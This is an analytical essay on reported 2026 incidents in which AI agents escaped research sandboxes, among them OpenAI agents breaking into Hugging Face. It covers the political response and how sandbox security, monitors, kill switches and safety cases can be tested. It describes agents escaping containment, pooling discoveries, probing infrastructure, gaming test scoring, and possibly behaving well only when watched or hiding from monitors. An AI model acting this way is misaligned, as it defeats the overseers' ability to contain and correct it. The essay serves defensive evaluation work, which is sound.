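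A government may do little of substance in response to public fear. Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many regulatory laws reassure a large, unorganised public while organised groups keep most of what they want. The public sees a ceremony or a statute, assumes that somebody is dealing with the threat, and stops pressing for action. Edelman's argument is about laws, so even a legally binding measure can be symbolic.

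### From July to December 2026

The order of events can rule out some causes, although it can rarely prove one.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the July disclosures have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Trump signs an order asking developers to share new models with the government voluntarily | No, the order came first |
| 11 July | Protesters march past AI developers' offices in San Francisco | No, the first disclosure came on 16 July |
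| Early September | Ten members of the House of Representatives ask for faster action on AI bills | Yes, and they cite the escapes |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects calls for guardrails | Only indirectly, through the demands he was rejecting |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence | Yes, and the sponsors cite the incidents |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord | Probably in part |
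| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for the Accord | Perhaps, but later events explain the timing as well |

The San Francisco march took place on the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, when nobody outside the company knew about the break-in. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* discusses the summer's events and includes a photograph of the march, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the protest for a reaction to them. The essay also says mistrust of AI is at an all-time high and links to the Pew survey from June. That survey also came before the disclosures, and its main figure only matches the one for 2023.

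The congressional response is easier to link to the escapes. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the ten House members came from both parties and wanted their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress. The incidents therefore made oversight more urgent but did not produce the ideas in those bills.

Warnings from inside the companies added to the pressure in September. Several current and former Anthropic employees, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Blaze Media writes that this "prompted" Amodei to publish his 12 September essay calling for a slower pace. The dates are consistent with that, but the essay also followed the disclosures and weeks of press coverage, and Amodei had been worried about AI risks for a decade. The warnings may have influenced the essay's timing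 more than his views.

Trump was unmoved. The White House played down the risks, and on 22 September he told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then backed letting the industry regulate itself.

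Public fear is probably why the Accord exists. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) places the meeting "amid growing concerns" about powerful AI, and a president who wanted no new rules would probably have had little reason to hold a signing ceremony that September if the public had been calm. But fear was not the only pressure on him. The heads of several leading laboratories had just called for a slower pace, and congressional elections were five weeks away.

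Trump had already chosen a voluntary scheme in June, before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the escapes, so public fear does not explain why the Accord was voluntary. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as advisers to a president who wanted AI development without restraints. The incidents meant that Trump needed to be seen doing more, but they did not change his view of regulation.

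The December meeting is the hardest to interpret. It set dates for the Accord a month after the Democrats won Congress and three days after Amodei outlined a federal law. Either event could have led the White House to act sooner. But any agreement eventually needs a timetable, and the order of events doesn't show that this one would have come later without the election.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

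Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, proposed the most drastic response. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including while a model is still in its sandbox, and would supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

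MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the senator's office gave the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason for the bill. It says the bill was introduced on 3 September, but other reports say the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. If the earlier date is right, Sanders was not responding to Amodei's essay. He was already hostile to the industry and had called in December 2025 for a halt to new data centres, but the escapes gave him a new argument.

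The sponsors describe superintelligence in two ways. Their summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* refers to a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains". Models already on sale arguably meet the first description. A law that carries prison sentences would need a single definition.

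Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The new Congress may be more likely to support it, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could veto it.

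The public seems to want something between this bill and the Accord. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. When Politico asked about a pause, 48 per cent supported it and 31 per cent opposed it.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's debate was about a particular victim, the government's own Medicare portal. The government was responding to that one breach, so the cause of its response is much clearer than in the United States. It also had little reason to talk about superintelligence when it could complain about OpenAI's late notification, which a reporting deadline could address.

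YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry rose in September, after a week of warnings from the industry. Fear can evidently spread without a local disaster. Britain had set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, so the government already had people testing models and did not have to devise a response in two weeks. However, the institute depends on developers' cooperation and had a containment failure of its own.

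### Whether the fear is exaggerated

Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Pew's figures don't fit well with the idea that companies manufactured the public's fear, because concern did not grow with their campaigns. It rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when Anthropic was a small company, and then stayed level for three years while the industry's publicity and lobbying expanded. Industry warnings may still have contributed to the early rise. In May 2023 Amodei, Altman and other laboratory heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, and could form their own opinions.

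People may not fear AI less as they get used to it. Most young adults use chatbots, yet among Americans under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) cites a Chapman University survey in which heavy users of AI worried less. This is weaker evidence because, as the reporter points out, enthusiasts may simply use AI more.

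Other critics object to the language. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures the real issues. He is right that the word suggests a rebellious machine and draws attention away from the people who built and configured the sandbox. But he does not think the incidents were trivial, and he describes them at length. He admits that some of what the agents did is hard to describe without human terms. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who expected to find a few escaped agents and instead found hundreds cooperating. She felt that this incident was more than halfway from those of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

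Cotra's judgement deserves some weight because she had read the agents' messages, but it is an impression, and she had been worried about AI takeover for years. Other specialists saw mainly bad configuration in the same events. The incidents support a fear of AI systems breaking into computers, since the systems did so repeatedly. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, which depends on how capable future models become and whether anyone can control them. The public was therefore fairly sensible to rank hacking far above extinction in the ABC poll. The September polls may overstate how strongly people feel, because pollsters asked during the most alarming weeks of the year, but dismissing the fear as a product of publicity would be a mistake.

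### Binding checks and reassuring promises

Public fear led to a binding check on American drug companies in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on the industry had been struggling in Congress. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and that an official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a reworked bill within months. Previously, a company could sell a new drug after a waiting period unless the agency objected. Under the new law, it had to prove that the drug worked and wait for the agency to approve it.

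The most useful feature of that law was that it kept a drug off the market if officials did nothing, whereas before 1962 the drug would have gone on sale. The rule kept working after newspapers stopped covering the issue, which is when Downs would expect a safeguard to weaken.

Under the Accord, a developer can keep training if the auditor is slow, the board committee is distracted or the White House loses interest. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, advanced development would instead stay paused until the new agency was ready. Amodei's outline would apply a waiting period to new models automatically, but the government would have to choose to block one. Common Dreams reports that when Amodei published the outline, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He is right if the law changes what happens by default when nobody is paying attention.

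Under a strict default, a government hostile to the industry could prolong the pause indefinitely by never staffing the agency, and a government that wanted rapid growth could staff it with people who approve everything. In both cases the law would be binding, but the public would not get the careful review it was promised.

At the December meeting, officials and companies set deadlines and repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The assessment may be correct, but unlike the deadlines, it doesn't commit anyone to act.

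If Edelman is right, the Accord should have calmed people. There is little sign of this so far. In the AP-NORC poll published nine days after the signing, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. One reason may be that many people distrust the Accord's sponsors. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and corrupt government officials were again the top fear in Chapman's survey. But Edelman was describing how pressure fades over years, and the public could lose interest in the Accord even if it changes nothing, so a poll in late 2027 would be a better test.

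Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think even a binding law could mislead people. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so official approval could amount to "safety-washing". Drug regulators have clinical trials to show whether a drug works. An AI regulator would need a comparably convincing test before the public could learn much from its approval of a model or the sandbox around it.

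## What evidence would show that a sandbox works

A developer can prepare a sandbox test much as investigators prepare a drug trial. Trials persuade doctors partly because the investigators write down in advance who will take the drug, what would count as failure, and how long they will watch for it. The developer likewise states where the sandbox's boundary lies and what kind of attacker it expects, and records the settings actually in force. It then attacks the sandbox with a model at least as capable as the one inside, measures how quickly staff can stop a model that gets out, and repeats the tests after every change. These steps depend on one another, because even ten thousand attacks prove little if nobody recorded the settings in force at the time.

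### The boundary, the attacker and the settings

A threat model is a security engineer's description of the attacker. For a sandbox, it should cover how good the AI is at hacking, how much computing power it can use in one attempt, what it knows about the sandbox, and whether other AIs can help it. The developer should also list everything the AI may contact, so that any other connection counts as an escape.

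OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July, they pooled discoveries and computing power across separate tests, which made them far more capable together than any one of them was alone. A sandbox could have passed every test against a lone agent and still failed against that group. The agents also used an unusually large amount of reasoning, so a test that allowed its attackers little reasoning would have been a poor guide to whether the sandbox could contain them.

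A cautious developer assumes that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers have followed this rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the equipment. The rule also suits AI agents, because an agent that can explore its sandbox for days will learn a lot about it.

Evidence about a sandbox's settings has to come from the running system rather than the design documents, because the misconfigurations of 2026 were differences between the two. A useful record is dated and generated automatically. It lists every connection the network allows, the software version in each layer, and each exception with the name of the person who approved it. Before every run, the developer can also try a harmless connection from inside the sandbox to its own server outside. This test takes almost no effort and would catch a route that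 somebody had left open, but not one that takes skill to find.

### A strong enough attacker

The best way to learn whether a model could break out of a sandbox is to let that model, or a more capable one, try. This is hard at the frontier because the model in training may soon be better at hacking than anyone or anything else the company could use to test the sandbox. The developer can partly compensate by giving its testers help that the contained model should not have, such as source code and network plans.

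If attackers find no way out of a sandbox, either the sandbox is good or the attackers are poor. To help tell which, engineers can secretly add 20 weaknesses to a copy of the sandbox and count how many the attackers find. If they find 18, they probably also find most real weaknesses of the same kind. If they find only 5, their failure to break out is weak evidence that the sandbox works.

The developer should also say beforehand what result would stop the training, because the test is only a formality if no result could delay a run. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asked whether red-teaming examines real risk or mainly satisfies outside demands for accountability. She was writing about a public contest to find problems in two released models, but her question about how the findings affect decisions also applies to sandboxes.

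### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times and the model never escapes. The true escape rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in 300 tries. If the model escapes with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

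(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model never escapes in n independent test runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its escape rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without an escape, the bound is 1 per cent, so the developer cannot rule out a rate of 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without an escape.

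Escapes can be rare enough that a small test would probably miss them. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a 300-run test would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of finding no cases. The developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general difficulty in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered software such as airliner flight controls, for which the target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be confident of that from testing alone, the software would have to run without failure for roughly a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. They also showed that if a person with no prior opinion of a system sees it run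 for some period without failing, they should give only about even odds that it will get through another period of the same length. By this reasoning, 300,000 clean runs would still leave about an even chance of at least one escape in the next 300,000.

The bound is also too low if the runs are related. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 tasks attempted ten times each. If all ten attempts at a task always end the same way, the developer has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5.5 per cent.

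AI runs are often related. In July, agents that found a way out told other agents about it. The six runs in Anthropic's review came from only three incidents, all in tests conducted by the same contractor.

The escape rate can also change while the developer is measuring it. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident, OpenAI found that agents probed their infrastructure increasingly often, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Clean runs from the first week of training may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the last week. The choice of tasks also matters, because a model has little reason to look for a way out if it can solve the tasks honestly.

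A different problem is that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 270 of 300 runs as tests and behaves well in all 300, only the other 30 show what it does when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the bound is again 10 per cent. The developer doesn't know how many runs the model recognised, so it can't make this correction reliably. The worry is realistic, since OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the July test would be scored, and many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the correct answer alone would not earn a pass. Ordering a model to attack the sandbox reduces the problem, because behaving well then means trying hard to break it. But the model could still hold back, and planted flaws are one of the few ways to catch it doing so.

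### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams of attackers working separately can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Say one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all the flaws there are. Its 30 would then be half of 60:

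40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain.

This estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Suppose the sandbox really has 100 flaws, and both teams know how to look for 60 of them but neither would think of the other 40. The teams could produce the same lists as before, and the calculation would still give 60, but 50 flaws would remain instead of 10. The method also counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally, so the number remaining doesn't measure the danger.

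Agents built on the same model are especially likely to produce similar findings. A developer would get a better estimate by pairing its own agents with human specialists, or with another company's model, and publishing how much the two sets of findings overlapped.

### When layers fail together

Developers often point to the number of layers around a model. Three layers that each fail 1 per cent of the time would all fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, if they failed independently, but very few real systems justify that assumption.

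Nuclear engineers estimate what share of each layer's failures comes from a cause that would disable every layer at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply. If each layer fails 1% of the time and that share is a tenth, all three layers fail together at least 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the one in a million expected if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. Reducing the share to a hundredth would lower the figure to about one in 10,000, so removing a shared service can reduce the risk more than adding another layer.

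John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some problems are hard, and different people get them wrong in similar ways.

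Layers are even less likely to fail independently under deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for flaws to combine. In 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, worked with OpenAI on the security of its agents. The testers found that flaws the company's engineers had at first judged harmless could be exploited in combination. A developer that claims a very small risk should therefore list what its layers share, including software, passwords and administrators. It should also list the monitoring system if an agent that breaks the sandbox could switch that system off.

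### Detection, shutdown and retesting

No feasible number of tests can show that a model will never escape, so the developer should also measure how long an escape would last. The timing should run from the moment the model crosses the boundary to the moment it can do nothing more outside, including through programs it has left on other machines. Unannounced drills give better figures than planned ones, and the slowest response is more informative than the average. The rule of 3/*n* applies here too, so a monitor that catches all 100 staged escapes could still miss up to 3 per cent of escapes like them.

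All of this evidence applies only to the model and setup tested. Strictly, the count of clean runs restarts at zero when either changes. No company could repeat 300,000 runs every time a researcher adds a tool. Instead, it can rerun every attack that ever succeeded, recheck all the connections, and reserve the full test for changes that affect the boundary or make the model better at hacking. Because a model in training changes continually, the developer also has to retest at set levels of ability rather than wait for the finished version.

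OpenAI's experience in July shows the value of a full retest. Repairing the known flaws in the shared service had not shown that the boundary would hold, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Attacking an isolated copy might have exposed the remaining problem before the hacking tests restarted.

### What OpenAI's attack tests show

OpenAI's published results include those of its autumn attack tests. According to Diario TI, teams of agents attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure and had access to its code and configuration. Their objectives included reaching an outside server and passing information between environments meant to be separate. TechCentral.ie reports that the models used included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and that the agents processed hundreds of billions of tokens, or fragments of text.

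The agents found flaws in almost every service that had kept an outside connection. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines by combining several flaws, and to exchange information between two supposedly separate machines through shared hardware. These results are good evidence that the attackers were capable and the test was serious. They are also evidence that the earlier setup was weak, since nearly every remaining connection was a possible way out.

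Outsiders can confirm some of the work. The agents discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, and Diario TI reports that researchers at the security company Imperva exploited it a day after corrected versions of the affected software appeared. OpenAI also contributed fixes to several open-source projects. Not all of the fixes were dramatic; according to the public notice for one, from February, the flaw was not known to endanger the host computer.

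The public cannot see how the sandbox performs after the repairs. The phrase "almost every" does not give the number of services or flaws, and OpenAI has not said how many separate teams it used or how far their findings overlapped. The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which could mean that few were left or that similar agents had run out of similar ideas. OpenAI expects stronger models to find weaknesses it does not know about today.

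ETV Bharat reproduced the company's claim that its agents found no easy route to the internet. The claim covered only routes the agents could use without alerting the monitors, so it depends partly on how good the monitors were.

### What its alert and shutdown times show

According to Business Today, monitoring probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents can then read the full record and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the real escape of 20 September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

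In August, OpenAI had set itself targets for these times. The table compares those targets with the two results, using Diario TI's account of how the September run ended.

| Stage | Target in August | July activity, replayed | Real escape in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the alert | 30 minutes after monitoring picks up concerning activity | About 30 minutes after the escape | Less than 15 minutes |
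| From the alert to a person's review | No figure | Not tested | About 3 minutes |
| From there to the stop | Pause within 30 minutes unless staff can rule out a real problem | Not tested | About 2.5 hours, by hand |

The replay shows that the new system can recognise what happened in July. This is a modest result, because investigators had already studied the incident closely, and OpenAI says it used what they learned to improve a monitor's ability to catch the same kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use new attacks designed by people who had not worked on the monitor.

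The September result is stronger evidence because nobody had arranged the escape. The escape was detected quickly, but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two hours longer than the August target allows for the most serious alerts. In July, a delay of 2.5 hours would still have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face, but a faster agent might leave less.

The 35-second stop that OpenAI announced in November addresses this weakness. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, each research job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has Control Room's permission. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses permission. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time instead of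 asking Control Room at every request. If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests. At launch this applied only to research on frontier models, according to a Russian report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

This design is sensible because a researcher's badly written code cannot prevent the stop. But in September, probably more than 2.5 hours passed between escape and shutdown, and 35 seconds is less than 0.5% of that. Most of the time was spent deciding and acting. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent test results, how often it has used the stop, or any figure for false alarms. False alarms matter because staff who see many of them tend to respond more slowly to the next alarm.

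The largest gap in the evidence is how many escapes the monitors miss. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get round its security, according to TechCentral.ie, but that can only mean all the attempts OpenAI knows about. The company admitted that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring missed in ordinary, open-ended work, in an account of how it monitors its coding agents quoted by SecurityBrief New Zealand.

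METR, an outside group, estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would therefore have missed 6 to 25 per cent of that activity. The estimate describes the system as of 21 July, before most of the improvements, and OpenAI says it now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluation. An updated estimate from METR would be more useful evidence than another replay.

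### Safety cases

A safety case assembles this kind of evidence into one argument that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment. That extension is essential for sandboxes, because in July the danger arose long before anyone deployed the model.

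A safety case for a training run might claim that no model in it could do serious harm outside the company. Three narrower claims would support that claim: the sandbox boundary holds against an attacker of stated strength, monitors detect within a stated time that a model has crossed it, and staff can stop the run before the model does serious harm. Each would rest on evidence, such as the record of settings, the attack tests and the drills. The case should also list what would invalidate it, such as a model scoring higher at hacking than the attackers in the tests did.

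*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that outside controls would prevent one. OpenAI said in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it is hard for the company to argue that Astra is unable to cause a catastrophe by attacking computers. OpenAI has to rely much more on its controls, so it needs better evidence that its sandbox works than it did for weaker models.

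OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj reports. In September its guidelines described safety cases mainly as an aspiration, so this is real progress. A reader still needs to know who approves the cases, whether anyone outside the company has read one, and how many the approver has rejected, because the requirement adds little more than paperwork if the approver never rejects any.

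In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades without such an accident, and they looked for documents to confirm it. The best protection against this mistake is to pay somebody to write the opposing case, with the same access to the evidence.

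### Scoring schemes

A customer comparing several developers may want something shorter than a safety case. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary, the handling of passwords and keys, and the logging of what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

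- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program inside could simply ignore the limit.
- 2: software enforces the limit, but an operator could change it.
- 3: the computer's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it while the program runs.
- 4: the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox.

The scale helps readers interpret vague language. If a developer says it "restricts" internet access, its network boundary could score anywhere from 1 to 3, while a machine with no network device scores 4.

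The author tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public disclosures but mostly could not, because the disclosures did not cover several layers. He scored the network boundary at about 2. Under the scheme's rules, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft if the network boundary and two other layers each score at least 2. OpenAI's network boundary failed in July, so the threshold looks too low for models that are good at hacking.

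He acknowledges that the scheme does not score what happens after containment fails, and that it scores logs without considering how soon a person sees a warning. The scheme also lets a buyer combine several products and take the best score in each layer, which ignores any weakness they share. Most of the scores for the 26 products rated so far come from reading documentation. Scores backed by the scheme's probe, which tests a real sandbox, deserve much more weight. He heads a software company that serves developers, so he has a commercial interest in how customers think about sandboxes, though his criticisms of the scheme are specific enough to check.

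For now, the scheme is most useful as a list of questions. A buyer can ask a developer for its seven scores and the evidence for each. If the developer won't score a layer, the buyer knows to ask more about it.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments, and the facts he sets out support both sides. He points out that the agents got through their only outside connection using a chain of previously unknown flaws, which suggests that a skilled model may be able to escape through any necessary connection. But he also says that OpenAI responded with "a band-aid", rebuilding the damaged server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A more careful company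 could have avoided that failure of ordinary maintenance.

The Coder executive puts more weight on maintenance and thinks a properly configured sandbox would have produced a very different result. He may be right about July, but his argument is less convincing for later models, since OpenAI's agents still found ways out of virtual machines after months of hardening. Maintenance removes known flaws but leaves unknown ones, which each new model is better at finding.

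A sandbox with no outside connection would avoid much of that contest, and it may well be enough for a short, dangerous test. Relying on one for months of training is much harder because researchers need outside connections. Even a perfect sandbox stops protecting the public once the company gives the model to its staff or sells it. Safety then depends on how the model behaves and who is watching it.

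These models need sandboxing, but the evidence so far does not support relying on it alone. Monitoring and a quick stop reduce the harm from an escape, though they are not fully independent of the sandbox, because an agent skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to hide from monitoring. Developers should therefore test the two abilities together.

### A checklist, from weakest to strongest evidence

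Each step below is stronger evidence than the one before, provided that the developer has also done the earlier ones.

1. The developer says that its sandbox is secure.
2. It publishes the boundary and the attacker it has planned for, including how much computing power the attacker has and whether agents can cooperate.
3. It produces a dated record of the actual settings, with every permitted connection and exception.
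4. It reports attacks by models at least as capable as the one inside, with the attackers' budget, the number of flaws found and the share of planted flaws missed.
5. It reports enough independent clean runs after the repairs to support a stated escape rate, and explains how it allowed for related runs and for models that recognise tests.
6. It times unannounced drills from the escape to the complete stop, and publishes the slowest result and the number of escapes missed.
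7. It repeats the relevant tests after each change of model or setup, and can show that a bad result has stopped a run.
8. People with no stake in the company choose their own attacks, get the same results and publish them.

OpenAI has done much of the fourth step but has said little that would let anyone judge the fifth. For the sixth, it has published times from one real escape and one replay, but no miss rate. If a developer offers only the first two steps, customers have only a description of a sandbox and should ask for the settings before considering anything else.

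## Who can check the evidence, and how independent they are

Outsiders cannot legally attack a developer's research sandbox without its permission. Almost everyone who checks a containment promise therefore works on terms that the developer has accepted, and those terms varied a great deal in autumn 2026. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who chose the checker? A company that picks its own can avoid the strict ones.
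2. Who pays? A checker that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.
3. What may it see? Someone who reads only design documents will miss a wrong setting on the running system.
4. What may it publish? If the company can block a report, readers see only the reports it likes.
5. What happens after a bad finding? The company may have to stop the work, or it may be free to carry on.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

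On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

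METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The ban on architecture hardly affects a sandbox check, because an assessor can examine a network boundary without knowing how the model inside is built. The ban on privileged material is more worrying, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach, which can make the resulting report privileged. METR might therefore be unable to read the most useful document about a failed sandbox.

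Some critics doubt that METR is independent, including David Sacks, who points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its funds come from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, though it accepts free access to companies' models.

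People with similar backgrounds can share blind spots, so the ties are worth knowing about. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so at least one critical finding did not end METR's role.

Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* explains that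 newcomers start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and do the work. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means Anthropic can block publication of a lowest-tier review.

Accenture, a consulting company, has the most obvious conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture also has a business group built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. A damaging report on Anthropic could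 therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem, saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Until then, a favourable report from Accenture deserves little weight and a critical one deserves a lot, because criticism would go against Accenture's own interest.

### What Altman pledged and what OpenAI signed

On 12 September, hours after Amodei promised embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

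Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

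In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners. But he argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

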